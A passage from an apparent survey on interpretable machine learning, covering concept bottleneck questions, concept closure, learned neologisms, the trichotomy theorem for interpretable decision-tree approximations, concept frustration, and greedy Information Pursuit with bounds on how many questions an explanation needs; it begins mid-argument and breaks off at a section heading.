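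Allowing every function of the input as a question would also make explanation trivial. One question could be "Does the classifier output 'flycatcher'?" Another option would be to number the 200 bird species and ask for each binary digit of the predicted species' number, which would identify any species in eight questions. These questions would match the classifier perfectly but would not explain why it chose that species. A list of questions is informative only because its author had to use questions the reader already understands.

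Restricting the questions can limit how faithful an explanation can be. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (2024) studies decision trees in which every fork must use a function from a chosen class of simple ones. For some combinations of class and target function, no tree, however deep, can approximate the target to arbitrary accuracy.

### What a concept means and how it is detected

Choosing a question is separate from building something that answers it. Knab and colleagues call the first task concept semantics (which concepts the model uses and what they mean) and the second concept grounding (how the model detects those concepts in data). They write the meanings of K concepts as S = (s₁, …, s_K), and use a function h_S to convert the network's condensed version of the input into one value per concept.

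A model can detect a concept wrongly even when the concept's meaning is clear. In the survey's example, a model given an image of a living room wrongly detects a bed, with a strength of 0.8. When a user sets that value to 0, the model changes its label to the correct one, "living room". But if the room contains a sofa bed, the user and the developer may disagree about whether it counts as a bed, and improving the detector won't settle that.

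The two jobs can come in either order. In a top-down design, someone first chooses the concepts and then trains a detector for each, as with the bird attributes. In a bottom-up design, an algorithm first finds recurring patterns in the data, and then people or a language model name each pattern after looking at examples. The survey describes the bottom-up order as particularly useful when people know little in advance about which concepts matter.

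The order changes what it means for an answer to be accurate. In a top-down design the meaning is fixed, so one can compare the detector's answers with the judgement of people who understand the term. In a bottom-up design, the pattern is initially whatever the detector responds to, so a question about it can't meet an accuracy requirement until someone names the pattern. If someone labels a pattern "stripes" and the detector also responds to ladders, the label may be wrong, and changing it would be enough to correct the error.

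### Concept closure

In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) propose four conditions for interpretable models. One of them, concept-closure invariance, formalizes the requirement that concepts mean the same thing in the model as they do to its user.

They start with a set of objects and a set of sentences that may be true of them. For a group of sentences T, let β(T) be all the objects that satisfy every sentence in T. For a group of objects M, let γ(M) be all the sentences that are true of every object in M. The pair (T, M) is a concept if

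M = β(T) and T = γ(M).

A concept pairs a set of objects with a set of sentences, where the objects are exactly those for which all the sentences are true, and the sentences are exactly those true of all the objects. Suppose we describe four animals with the sentences "flies", "four-legged" and "furry". Only the bat and the dog are furry, and "furry" is the only sentence true of both, so the two animals and that sentence form a concept. The dog is the only four-legged animal, but it is also furry, so "four-legged" alone doesn't form a concept. Adding a lizard, which has four legs and no fur, would make it one.

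A translation replaces sentences in one vocabulary, such as the model's, with sentences in another, such as the user's. It is sound if it preserves the concept, so that both sentences apply to the same objects. In Barbiero and colleagues' example, translating "black" into French as "noir" is sound, but translating it as "un" (one) is not. The condition also explains why a decision tree over single pixels is hard to understand even though every fork is simple. "Pixel 40 is dark" doesn't correspond to any concept the user has.

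The answerer and the reader should sort the inputs in the same way for each question in the set. Suppose a detector for "furry" has learned to return "yes" for any animal without feathers. It returns "yes" for the bat and the dog and "no" for the sparrow and the penguin, as a person would. But it also returns "yes" for the lizard, which has neither feathers nor fur, while a person would answer "no". Translating the detector's "furry" as the user's "furry" is therefore sound for the first four animals, but not when the lizard is included.

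Barbiero and colleagues write that concept bottleneck models satisfy the condition by construction, because they have to use concepts from the user's vocabulary. That seems too generous, because using the user's word for a detector's output doesn't ensure that the detector outputs "yes" for the right inputs, as the wrong answers about melanoma showed. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, describes the usual practice more modestly. Developers train the model to reduce the difference between its concepts and a set of reference answers, and some difference usually remains.

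### Concepts without words

All of this assumes that the user has a suitable concept to translate into. Hewitt and colleagues argue that often there isn't one, on the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. Their best-known example is the 37th move by the Go program AlphaGo in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which surprised expert players. The program may have recognised a general pattern that people had not thought of. They also describe work by Schut and colleagues (2023), who extracted unfamiliar concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing new words for machine concepts that have no human counterpart.

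One objection is that existing words are enough, because people can describe a new idea with a longer combination of old ones. Hewitt and colleagues agree that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, but reply that long descriptions are clumsy and hard to combine. Without the word "house", for example, people could hardly coin "houseboat". Their claim is weaker than the paper's title suggests. A question in an explanation can be a paragraph long if necessary, so the lack of a single word makes the question slower to read but doesn't rule it out.

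A later experiment gives the objection some support. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a small language model new words for seven behaviours, such as flattering the user or answering in a single sentence. They adjusted only the numbers that represent each new word. On average, using the word in a request closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples. When they asked the model what the word meant and used its long description instead, the description closed 83%. The first one-word synonym the model gave closed only 25%.

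Long descriptions therefore did nearly as well as new words, although for one behaviour (using the word "like" very often) the description closed only 32% of the gap, while the new word closed all of it. But the researchers had produced the training examples by asking another model for each behaviour in plain English, so every concept in this part of the experiment already had a human wording. We can't conclude much from these results about concepts that lack one.

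A more worrying result of the same experiment is that a question made entirely of familiar words can mean something different to the language model that answers it. The model offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers, though no English speaker would expect "lack" to mean "brief". Asking the model for "a lack answer" reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request to a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reduced the median from 37 sentences to 4.

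A question can also use example images, rather than words, to specify a concept. *FaCT* (2025) asked people to rate how well each of 46 collections of images matched a single understandable concept. Its instructions included an example that was hard to name but visually clear. A question could refer to such a collection directly, as in "Does this photograph contain what these nine have in common?"

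Another objection to the argument for new words is that the differences between human and machine concepts will disappear as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues reply that machines that surpass people will probably widen the gap, and that models still react to tiny changes in a prompt in ways nobody can explain. The first point is weaker, because a program can play better chess than any person while using ideas that a person can learn, as the grandmasters did.

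The harder case is a concept that people can't learn at all. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for those that affect a model's behaviour but that no one can effectively translate into human terms. They propose a conjecture called explanatory optimism, which in its weak form holds that people can understand most of what matters for a model's behaviour. They leave arguing for it to later work. The AlphaZero result is slightly encouraging, but Schut and colleagues had looked specifically for concepts they could teach.

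## Can a property that cannot be asked about be rebuilt from other questions?

An explanation can remain as faithful when a property is left out of the question set, because the answers to other questions may determine that property. Suppose a classifier outputs "bird" for animals with feathers and "not a bird" for the rest, but the question set doesn't include "Has feathers?" For the bat, sparrow, penguin and dog, the omission hardly matters, since the animals with feathers are exactly those that aren't furry. The table adds a lizard and a snake.

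| Animal | Flies? | Four-legged? | Furry? | Has feathers? (not available) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bat | yes | no | yes | no |
| Sparrow | yes | no | no | yes |
| Penguin | no | no | no | yes |
| Dog | no | yes | yes | no |
| Lizard | no | yes | no | no |
| Snake | no | no | no | no |

As before, "Furry?" is not enough on its own because of the lizard, but for the first five animals "not furry and not four-legged" is exactly equivalent to the missing question. A strategy that starts with "Furry?" can stop after a "yes" for the bat and the dog, but it needs a second question for the other three. It therefore asks 1.6 questions on average instead of one.

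The snake prevents this. The penguin and the snake both get "no" three times, so they are in the same cell, and any strategy must give them the same output. The classifier gives them different outputs, so no strategy can agree with it on more than five of the six animals. If the classifier received only penguins and snakes, in equal numbers, the best possible agreement would be 50%.

For a finite set of inputs, the available questions can rebuild a missing property exactly when any two inputs that differ in that property also differ in their answer to at least one of the questions. Adding "Has legs?" would therefore separate the penguin from the snake just as well as asking about feathers. The property also doesn't always have to be rebuilt for every input. If the classifier output "yes" only for animals that have feathers and fly, it would output "no" for both the penguin and the snake.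 The original three questions would then determine its output even though they don't determine which animals have feathers.

### The cost of rebuilding

Sometimes two questions can replace a missing one, but sometimes it takes many more. The standard example is parity, which is whether the number of ones in a string of ones and zeros is odd or even. *On the communication complexity of XOR functions* (2009) compares trees in which each question is about one bit with trees in which a question can be about the parity of any group of bits. Changing any single bit changes the parity, so the first kind of tree needs n questions to find the parity of n bits, while the second needs one. With 20 bits, one parity question replaces a tree with 1,048,576 end points.

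Stopping early doesn't help either. *A Strong Direct Sum Theorem for Distributional Query Complexity* (2024) proves that when all strings are equally likely, any path that leaves a bit unread is right exactly half the time. To be right three quarters of the time, a tree has to read all n bits for half of the strings, an average of n/2 questions. It can do this by tossing a coin to decide whether to read every bit or guess without reading any.

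The same argument shows how much one missing question can matter. If only 19 of the 20 bits can be read, both values of the last bit are equally likely whatever the other answers are, so the best agreement falls from 100% to 50%, the same as with no answers at all. This extreme case depends on the inputs as well as the target. If the missing bit were 1 only a tenth of the time, regardless of the others, a strategy could assume it was 0 and be right 90% of the time. If it always matched one of the other bits, agreement would stay at 100%. But small parities do occur in practice. In the earlier example, either of two markings points to a disease but both together do not, which is the parity of two bits.

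### The trichotomy

The number of single-bit questions needed for parity grows without limit as strings get longer. For other targets, a fixed number of questions suffices for any number of inputs. In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan and colleagues prove that there is no intermediate case if the questions meet a certain condition.

Their set-up has two ingredients. The base class H is the set of questions that a tree may use at its forks, and it can be infinite. The target c is a function that returns yes or no, such as a classifier with two outputs. A tree's depth is the largest number of questions on any of its paths, and its error is the probability that it disagrees with the target:

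error = P( T(X) ≠ c(X) ),

where T is the tree and the input X comes from a distribution P.

The target is approximable if, for every distribution P and every ε > 0, there is a finite-depth tree over H with error at most ε. It is interpretable if a function of ε alone also bounds the depth, so that one can state in advance how many questions a given accuracy will take, without knowing which inputs will be common. "Interpretable" here refers only to the number of questions, so a tree can satisfy the definition even if its questions make no sense to anyone.

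The theorem states that exactly one of three things is true of any H and c, provided that H has bounded VC dimension (a limit on how varied the questions are, explained below):

- **Not approximable.** For some distribution, every tree over H has an error above some fixed level, however deep it is.
- **Approximable but not interpretable.** Trees can get as close to the target as anyone likes, but no depth that depends only on ε works for every distribution.
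- **Interpretable at constant depth.** There is a number κ, which depends only on H and c, such that a tree of depth at most κ is enough for every distribution and every ε.

By the theorem, if the necessary depth has a limit that depends only on the accuracy, then a single limit works for every accuracy. The depth therefore can't keep growing at a predictable rate as the error shrinks, for example by a few questions for each extra decimal place of accuracy.

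### A disk and half-planes

Bressan and colleagues use the example of a disk in the plane, with questions about which side of a straight line a point is on. These questions can approximate the disk because a polygon with enough sides is nearly a disk. Few questions are needed when the inputs are spread evenly over a square that just encloses the disk. Six questions about lines through the centre identify which of 64 equal wedges a point lies in, and a seventh tests whether the point is inside that wedge's side of a 64-sided polygon. The resulting decision tree is wrong on about 0.13% of the square.

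But a disk isn't interpretable with half-planes, since for any fixed depth, some distribution of inputs makes every tree of that depth inaccurate. Suppose half of the inputs are evenly spaced around the edge of the disk, and the other half are directly outside them, further from the centre by a millionth of the radius. A tree of depth seven has at most 127 lines, and each can pass between only a few of these pairs. When no line separates a pair, the tree gets one of the two points wrong, so any such tree is wrong on at least 47% of the inputs. More questions would reduce the error, but placing the outer points closer to the edge would raise it again.

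The example falls under the other cases if we change the questions or the target. If only vertical lines are allowed, no tree can distinguish the centre of the disk from a point directly above the disk, so the disk isn't even approximable. If the target is a triangle and all lines are allowed, three questions classify every point correctly, so the triangle is interpretable with κ = 3.

### Odd and even numbers

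The same contrast is easier to calculate with the natural numbers, which Bressan and colleagues also use for examples. Suppose the target is "Is n even?" and every question has the form "Is n at most k?" for some k. A tree of depth ten can separate all the numbers from 1 to 1,000 and so label them perfectly, but it can split the numbers from 1 to a million into at most 1,024 groups of consecutive numbers. Odd and even numbers alternate within each group, so if all million numbers are equally likely, the tree labels at most 50.05% of them correctly. A tree of depth 20 could label all the numbers up to a million perfectly, but not all those up to a trillion.

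So evenness is approximable here, because any distribution has most of its probability below some large number, but it isn't interpretable. If the question set included "Is the last binary digit 1?", that question alone would determine whether a number is even.

Any two different numbers get different answers to some question of the form "Is n at most k?", so every cell contains just one number. When the set of inputs is countable, meaning its members can be listed one after another, as with all the files a computer could ever store, a target is approximable exactly when it is constant within every cell. This is because a tree only has to handle a finite group of inputs that covers all but ε of the probability, and finitely many questions can separate those in different cells.

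For uncountable sets, a property can be constant within every cell and still not be recoverable from the questions. Suppose X is drawn uniformly from the real numbers between 0 and 1, and each question is whether X equals a particular number. These questions distinguish any two values, but the answer to every question in a tree is almost certainly "no", so no tree can predict whether X is below one half better than chance.

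### Why the depth becomes constant

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how varied a class of questions is. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) gives the standard definition, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class shatters. A class shatters a set if, for every way of assigning "yes" and "no" to its members, some question in the class gives exactly those answers. The questions "Is n at most k?" have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them gives "yes" for a number and "no" for a smaller one. Half-planes have a VC dimension of 3, because they can divide the corners of a triangle in all eight ways but cannot divide any four points in all sixteen.

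The proof of the trichotomy depends on two ideas, boosting and majority vote, and the first five animals are enough to show how they work. Consider three very crude rules for detecting feathers:

- The animal has feathers unless it is furry. This is wrong only about the lizard.
- The animal has feathers unless it has four legs. This is wrong only about the bat.
- The animal never has feathers. This is wrong about the sparrow and the penguin.

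No two rules are wrong about the same animal, so the majority vote of the three is always right. This vote is equivalent to the earlier rule, "not furry and not four-legged". The three error rates add up to at most 1, so at least one of the rules is wrong no more than a third of the time, however common each animal is.

The proof derives the first fact from the second. Suppose that for every distribution there is a tree of depth d that is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ, where γ may be tiny. Boosting finds such a tree, gives more weight to the inputs it got wrong, finds another tree for the reweighted inputs, and repeats. A majority vote among slightly more than ln(m)/(2γ²) trees can be right about all m inputs. With γ = 1/6, that is 125 trees for a thousand inputs and 249 for a million.

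This number still grows with m, but the dependence can be removed if H has bounded VC dimension. Boosting produces a mixture of trees in which a clear majority is right about each input. A random sample of k trees from the mixture can preserve that majority for every input at once, where k depends on γ, d and the VC dimension but not on m. The k trees can then be combined into one by attaching a copy of the second tree to each leaf of the first, and so on, and labelling each final leaf with the majority vote. The combined tree has depth at most k × d.

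The argument extends to an arbitrary distribution by drawing a large sample of inputs from it and building the stacked tree for that sample. Trees of depth k × d have bounded VC dimension, so if the sample is large enough, a tree that classifies all of it correctly makes errors on at most a fraction ε of the distribution. The depth does not depend on ε. A guarantee of 51% accuracy on every distribution, at one fixed depth, therefore implies interpretability at constant depth.

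### When the questions are too varied

Without a bound on the VC dimension, boosting still limits the depth to something proportional to log(1/ε), but this limit can't always be improved to a constant. In one counterexample, each input is a panel of witnesses to a yes/no fact, and exactly a third of them lie, in any combination. Question i returns the answer of witness i, with the numbering starting over if the panel has fewer than i witnesses. A randomly chosen witness is right two thirds of the time, so for every distribution of panels, some single question is right about that often. Taking the majority answer of enough witnesses makes the error as small as desired. But if panels can be of any size, ten answers can't reduce the error below about (1/3)¹⁰, or one in 59,000, because those ten witnesses may all be lying. This target is therefore interpretable in the sense defined above, but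 not at constant depth.

Bressan and colleagues extend part of their analysis to unbounded VC dimension and leave part of that case open.

Most question sets in use are finite, so their VC dimension is automatically bounded. A set of n questions can shatter at most log₂ n inputs, which is eight for the 312 bird questions. Even the set of all strings of up to 100 characters from a 30-character alphabet has a VC dimension of at most 490. But a tree can ask all n questions in a finite set, so any approximable target is also interpretable, with κ no larger than n. For the birds, the theorem therefore guarantees only that 312 questions are enough if any number is. The theorem is more informative for infinite families of questions, such as thresholds on a measurement or lines through a picture, where a target can be approximable but not interpretable.

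### Algebra and closure

Bressan and colleagues also characterise the possible targets using two operations on the base class H. The algebra generated by H contains every function built from finitely many questions in H with "and", "or" and "not". These are exactly the functions that finite trees over H can compute. The closure of a class adds the functions that its members can approximate arbitrarily well. For a countable set of inputs, a function belongs to the closure if some sequence of members eventually settles on the function's value at each input.

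On countable sets, the difference between the two good cases is the order of these operations:

c is approximable ⇔ c is in the closure of the algebra generated by H

c is interpretable at constant depth ⇔ c is in the algebra generated by the closure of H

An approximable target is a limit of combinations of questions, which may get longer and longer, while an interpretable target is a combination of finitely many limits of single questions. For example, a disk is a limit of polygons with more and more sides, each combining more half-planes than the last. A triangle combines three half-planes and needs no limit.

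The second line needs the closure because an interpretable target may not equal any tree exactly. Suppose the inputs are fractions, the target is "Is x below 1/2?", and the available questions are "Is x at most a?" for every a below 1/2. No finite combination of these questions separates all the fractions below 1/2 from 1/2 itself. But for any distribution, the single question "Is x at most a?" has an error as small as required when a is close enough to 1/2, so κ is 1.

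This gives a way to judge a proposed new question. If it is already in the algebra generated by the old questions, adding it can make explanations shorter but not more faithful, as with "Has feathers?" when there is no snake. If it is outside the algebra's closure, adding it lets us approximate at least one target that we couldn't before, namely the new question itself.

### From existence to an actual tree

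The definitions are strict because they require a tree for every distribution. A hospital's classifier receives one mix of patients, which may be as easy as the evenly filled square was for the disk. If a target isn't interpretable in this sense, that is therefore weak evidence against a short explanation in one particular setting. A positive result may also be of little use, since κ can be far too large for a reader. The theorem covers only targets with two outputs, but a classifier for 200 species can be treated as eight such targets, one for each binary digit of the species' number, with their trees stacked.

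A larger limitation is that the theorem shows trees exist but gives no practical way to find them. The proof assumes that someone can supply a slightly useful tree for each reweighted distribution. Separate research addresses how to learn trees. For example, *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (2026) analyses greedy methods, which add one fork at a time, without assuming that all inputs are equally likely.

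*PAC Learning with Query Feedback* (2026) studies a related quantity for questions about an unknown label. Its "identification depth" is the least depth of a tree that tells all the candidate labels apart, or infinity if no tree can. If the query dimension D, another measure of the problem, is finite, the identification depth grows at most in proportion to D times the logarithm of the number of candidates. This bound is much closer to a usable estimate than an unspecified constant, but it applies to identifying a label exactly, not to approximating a classifier.

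The trichotomy itself seems to have had little direct follow-up. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026) cite it in a single sentence of *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* and offer a practical way to handle inputs that the questions can't settle. Their trees have a third possible output, "defer", which passes the input to an uninterpretable classifier. For the six animals, such a tree could label the bat, sparrow, dog and lizard itself and defer on the penguin and the snake. The combined system would then match the classifier on all six, with a complete explanation for four. Because the tree also decides when to defer, a reader can see which answers led to a deferral.

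They tested this on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts as the questions. They chose a depth of eight because such a tree can have up to 256 end points, enough for one per species. The combined system was as accurate as a concept bottleneck model whose second stage was a neural network with about 60,000 parameters. The tree alone labelled 57% of the photographs. For the other 43%, the list of answers explains only why the tree didn't assign a label. That is a real loss, but it seems preferable to an incomplete list that looks complete.

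Finding the best tree is NP-complete, and in the same experiments, Schwartz and colleagues' exact search ran out of memory on the two largest of their 20 datasets. It clearly outperformed the greedy methods on the three artificial MONK datasets. These resemble parity problems in that no single feature reveals anything about the label, so a method that judges one question at a time has no basis for choosing between questions. On the remaining 15 datasets, exact search and the greedy methods were within 0.6 percentage points of one another on average. Greedy methods can therefore miss much better trees, but on ordinary data the difference may often be small.

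### Concept frustration

Developers may not know that a property is missing. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, propose a way to detect this from the relations between the known concepts. They imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving towards one pole means moving away from the other, but a traveller who dives into the ocean gets closer to both. Depth, which the traveller has no concept of, breaks the expected relation between the two distances.

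Their formal definition compares directions in the space of values inside a network. Two directions represent known concepts, and an algorithm that looks for recurring patterns without human labels supplies a third. Each pair of directions has a similarity between −1 and 1. The three are "frustrated" if

sign(similarity of the two known concepts) ≠ sign(product of their similarities to the third).

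In the example, both distances shrink with depth, but on the surface one grows as the other shrinks. Parisini and colleagues call this a contradiction, which is too strong. Two quantities that are each negatively correlated with a third need not be positively correlated with each other. The vote shares of three parties, for instance, are often all negatively correlated with one another.

The similarities give more weight to directions that the output of a separately trained classifier is sensitive to, especially for inputs near the boundary between "yes" and "no". In 50 simulations each of a round and a flat Earth, where the task was to tell whether a treasure lay within a given radius, the weighted frustration score averaged 0.198 for the round Earth and 0.126 for the flat one. An unweighted score didn't distinguish them. However, the flat Earth should have had no frustration, so a developer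 couldn't tell from a score of 0.126 alone whether a concept was missing.

### The accuracy formula

Parisini and colleagues also calculate how accurate a classifier can be when it sees only the known concepts. They assume that all concepts are numbers with a joint normal distribution, and that the label is "yes" when a weighted sum of the known and unknown concepts, plus noise, is above zero. The best possible accuracy is then

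accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) × arctan √(S / R).

S is the variance of the part of the sum that the known concepts can predict, and R is the variance of the rest. If S is zero, the accuracy is 50%. If S and R are equal, it is 75%, and it approaches 100% as R shrinks. Both quantities break down further:

S = T₁ + 2T₂ + T₃ and R = T₄ + noise.

T₁ is the contribution of the known concepts alone. T₃ is how much of the unknown concepts' contribution can be recovered from the known ones, and T₄ is how much cannot. T₂ is positive if the recovered part reinforces the known concepts' contribution and negative if it works against it.

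The simplest case has one known and one unknown concept with equal weights and variances, no noise, and a correlation of ρ. The ratio S/R is then (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0, the known concept alone gives an accuracy of 75%. With ρ = 0.5, it partly stands in for the missing one, and accuracy rises to 83%. With ρ = −0.5, the two tend to cancel, and accuracy falls to 67%. This is a numerical version of rebuilding feathers from other answers, except that the rebuilding can partly succeed. It also shows that the formula isn't specific to frustration, which requires two known concepts.

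To test the effect of frustration, Parisini and colleagues trained concept bottleneck models on 600 simulated datasets with 50 concepts, 10 to 40 of them known. Average accuracy was 78.3% when the unknown concepts were independent of the known ones, 71.8% when they were correlated in a consistent way, and 69.9% when they were frustrated. A classifier without a bottleneck was about 93.5% accurate in all three conditions, so the tasks themselves had not become harder.

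The difference due to frustration is thus about two points, much less than the drop that came with either kind of correlation. The formula doesn't explain that larger drop. In both correlated conditions, T₃ typically rose by several hundred or more, compared with an average of 251 for T₁, while T₂ hardly changed and T₄ stayed fixed, so the best achievable accuracy should have gone up. The trained models also predicted the known concepts much less accurately in these conditions, with a mean squared error of 40.9 or 63.7 instead of 2.1. It seems likely that the models had trouble in training and that the known concepts still contained the information.

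The two tests on real data each compared a model that used two concepts with one that used three. In the first, the models detected sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines using positive and negative sentiment, and the third concept was intensity of sentiment. In the second, they distinguished gulls from terns in 887 photographs using white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and the third concept was a solid wing pattern. Adding the third concept reduced the frustration score in both tasks, but the reductions were barely significant (p = 0.049 for each). Accuracy rose from 72.8% to 80.5% for sarcasm and from 63.9% to 75.5% for birds, but neither gain was statistically significant (p = 0.058 and 0.097). Parisini and colleagues didn't try adding a relevant third concept that wasn't frustrating, so any useful extra concept might have produced the same improvement.

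## How is the next question chosen, and how many are needed?

Even when a question set determines the output, an explanation that includes every answer is too long to read. For the birds it would have 312 entries. A strategy therefore has to reach the output in few questions, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues state this as an optimisation problem over all possible strategies:

minimise the average number of questions asked

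subject to: the answers are sufficient to within ε on average.

The constraint is the tolerance defined earlier. Because the objective is an average, the best strategy gives common inputs short explanations and allows longer ones for rare inputs.

The problem is NP-complete, as is finding the best decision tree, so every known method can require a search that grows extremely fast with the number of questions. Even at depth three, the bird questions allow about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ trees, since the root can hold any of 312 questions, each of the two nodes below it any of 311, and each of the four below those any of 310. In practice, researchers build the path greedily, one question at a time.

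### Information gain

The usual measure of the best question is information gain. It is based on entropy, the standard name for the uncertainty H used earlier. In bits, the entropy of an output Y is

H(Y) = Σ over outputs y of p(y) × log₂(1 / p(y)).

For 200 equally likely species, this is log₂ 200 = 7.64 bits. The gain of a question is the entropy before its answer minus the average entropy after it:

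gain(q | history) = H(Y | history) − H(Y | history and the answer to q).

Information theorists call this the mutual information between the answer and the output, given the history.

If the bat, sparrow, penguin and dog are equally likely, the output ("bird" or "not a bird") has one bit of uncertainty before any question is asked. "Flies?" leaves the full bit, so its gain is 0, and "furry?" leaves no uncertainty, so its gain is 1. For "four-legged?", a "yes" leaves no uncertainty, while a "no" leaves 0.92 bits and occurs three quarters of the time. On average 0.69 bits remain, so the gain is 0.31.

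A question's gain changes with the answers already given. If "furry?" isn't available, the best first question is "four-legged?". After a "no", the gain of "flies?" rises from 0 to 0.25 bits, because it now separates the penguin from the other remaining animals. Three quarters of the inputs reach this second question, so the two questions together remove 0.31 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.5 bits.

The gains can be added in the same way for any strategy. Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove that, when distance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the constraint in the optimisation problem is equivalent to requiring the gains to add up to within ε of the total information the input contains about the output. Because the gains have to reach a fixed total, it is natural to ask the question with the largest gain first, although this doesn't always give the shortest list.

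### Information Pursuit, step by step

For a given input, Information Pursuit runs as follows:

1. Start with an empty history and the general probability of each label.
2. Compute the gain of every available question, given the history.
3. Ask the question with the largest gain, breaking ties arbitrarily.
4. Add the answer to the history and update the label probabilities.
5. Stop if the stopping rule allows it, and otherwise return to step 2.

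Chattopadhyay and colleagues use two stopping rules. The first is to stop when no question has a gain above a small threshold, which suits tasks where the label may stay uncertain however many questions are asked. They used it for the birds, with a threshold of 0.007, and for the news headlines, with 0.001. The second is to stop when some label has a probability of at least 1 − ε, which suits tasks where the input determines the label. They used it for handwritten digits, with a required probability of 99%.

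Both rules also have a patience parameter T. Once the condition is met, it must hold for T more questions before the questioning stops. The researchers choose T by testing different values on held-out data. For pictures of clothing and of handwritten Japanese characters, they required 99% confidence for five questions in a row. This made the explanations slightly longer but protected against stopping on a confident guess that the next answer would have overturned.

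### Bounds on the number of questions

A yes/no answer can carry at most one bit, so no strategy can identify the label with fewer than H(Y) questions on average. If the question set contains every yes/no function of the label, Information Pursuit comes close to this limit. Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove that when the input determines the label,

H(Y) ≤ average number of questions ≤ H(Y) + 1.

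For 200 equally likely species, that is between 7.64 and 8.64 questions. The upper limit holds because a question can test membership in any group of species, so each question can cut the remaining probability roughly in half, unless one species already has most of it.

A restricted question set may contain no question that comes close to halving the possibilities. No visible attribute picks out an arbitrary hundred of the 200 species. In the extreme case, the only questions available are "Is it a flycatcher?", "Is it a kingbird?" and so on, one per species. Any strategy then has to go through the species one at a time, which takes 100.5 questions on average, so both the greedy strategy and the best possible one exceed the upper limit.

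Greedy choice can also be much worse than the best strategy using the same set of questions. Loveland (1985) constructed problems with n labels in which greedy choice needs at least n/16 times as many questions as the best strategy, which is 12.5 times as many for 200 labels. In 2022, finding a useful guarantee for restricted question sets was still an open problem.

Chattopadhyay, Haeffele and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Bounds for Active Binary Testing with Information Maximization*, found a condition under which greedy choice is provably efficient. Suppose that at every step, until the label is known, the question it selects has a probability of "yes" within δ of one half. Suppose also that the label determines every answer, and that all the answers together determine the label. Then

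average number of questions ≤ H(Y) / h(1/2 + δ),

where h(p) is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability p. The proof is short. Each question asked before the label is known has an answer with at least h(1/2 + δ) bits of entropy. The label determines all the answers, so together they can't contain more than H(Y) bits, and the bound follows by division. Even a lopsided δ of 0.4, where the split may be 90 to 10, at most roughly doubles the minimum.

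They tested this by playing twenty questions with the 200 birds and with 50 kinds of animal described by 85 attributes. All labels were equally likely.

| | Birds (312 questions) | Animals (85 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| H(Y), the minimum for any strategy | 7.64 | 5.64 |
| Greedy choice, actual average | 7.70 | 5.73 |
| Bound from δ and H(Y) | 8.93 | 6.17 |
| Loveland's earlier bound, also based on δ | 17.44 | 12.69 |
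| Dasgupta's bound (2004), with no assumption about splits | 161.86 | 88.31 |

Greedy choice came within a tenth of a question of the theoretical minimum in both games, so a better strategy would gain almost nothing on data like these. The bound is less useful for predicting how many questions will be needed because, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues point out, nobody knows δ in advance. They obtained 0.22 by running the greedy strategy on every bird, which already shows how many questions it needs.

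The assumption that the label determines every answer matters more. The researchers gave every photograph of a species the same answers, and the average was 7.70 questions. In the 2022 experiment, a trained network answered from the photograph, and the average was 14.7. The two experiments also used different stopping rules, so wrong answers may not account for the whole difference.

A second bound allows for wrong answers. If each answer is flipped independently with probability α, the denominator becomes h(1/2 + δ) − h(α), with δ now measured on the answers after flipping. Suppose the true answers always split the birds within 0.22 of one half and a tenth of the recorded answers are wrong. The bound then rises from 8.93 to about 17.4 questions, and it can apply only to strategies that stop at a confidence of about 96% or less. The theorem doesn't cover correlated mistakes, which real detectors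 probably make, for instance when a photograph is dark.

The assumption also fails when the output is coarser than the questions. "Flies?" divides the bat, sparrow, penguin and dog evenly. Its answer provides a full bit of information if the task is to name the animal, but none if the output is only "bird" or "not a bird". An even split guarantees progress only when the label determines the answer to the question.

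### How greedy choice fails

The simplest failure occurs when the output is the exclusive-or of two fair bits and there is one question for each bit. Neither answer alone gives any information about the output, so both questions start with zero gain. A strategy that stops at zero gain would ask nothing and be right 50% of the time, even though the question set is sufficient.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove that once all inputs with the same history have the same label probabilities, every remaining question has zero gain. The underlying problem is that the stopping rule relies on the converse, which is false. Every remaining question can have zero gain even when inputs with the same history have different label probabilities.

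Setting the patience to T = 1 fixes this case, because the strategy must ask one more question before it can stop. After it asks about either bit, asking about the other provides a full bit of information. The confidence rule would also continue, since 50% is far below 99%, but it isn't suitable when the label stays uncertain even given the whole input.

The patience needed depends on the other questions in the set. Suppose the set contains the two useful questions and eight irrelevant ones, and the strategy breaks ties at random. With T = 5, it picks at least one of the useful questions 78% of the time before it stops. If the set contains 310 irrelevant questions instead, this falls to 3%. For the parity of n bits, the strategy has to ask n − 1 questions with zero gain before one becomes informative.

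Greedy choice can also waste questions even when it doesn't stop early. Suppose the two bits are joined by ten weak hints, and each hint independently matches the output 60% of the time. A hint always has a small positive gain, while each bit has none until the other is known, so Information Pursuit asks for all ten hints first. Even if they all agree, the confidence is only 98.3%, so if the stopping threshold is 99%, it still has to ask for both bits. It uses twelve questions when two would have been enough, and the first ten answers add nothing to the explanation once the last two are known.

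*Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) reports that greedily reducing uncertainty often performs poorly when the answers are noisy and depend on one another. Its algorithm, ECED, scores each question with a substitute objective that accounts for these dependencies, and the result is provably near-optimal. Another remedy is to look several questions ahead. Looking two ahead would solve the exclusive-or, but the number of question-and-answer sequences to examine multiplies with every extra step.

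### Estimating the gain with a generative model

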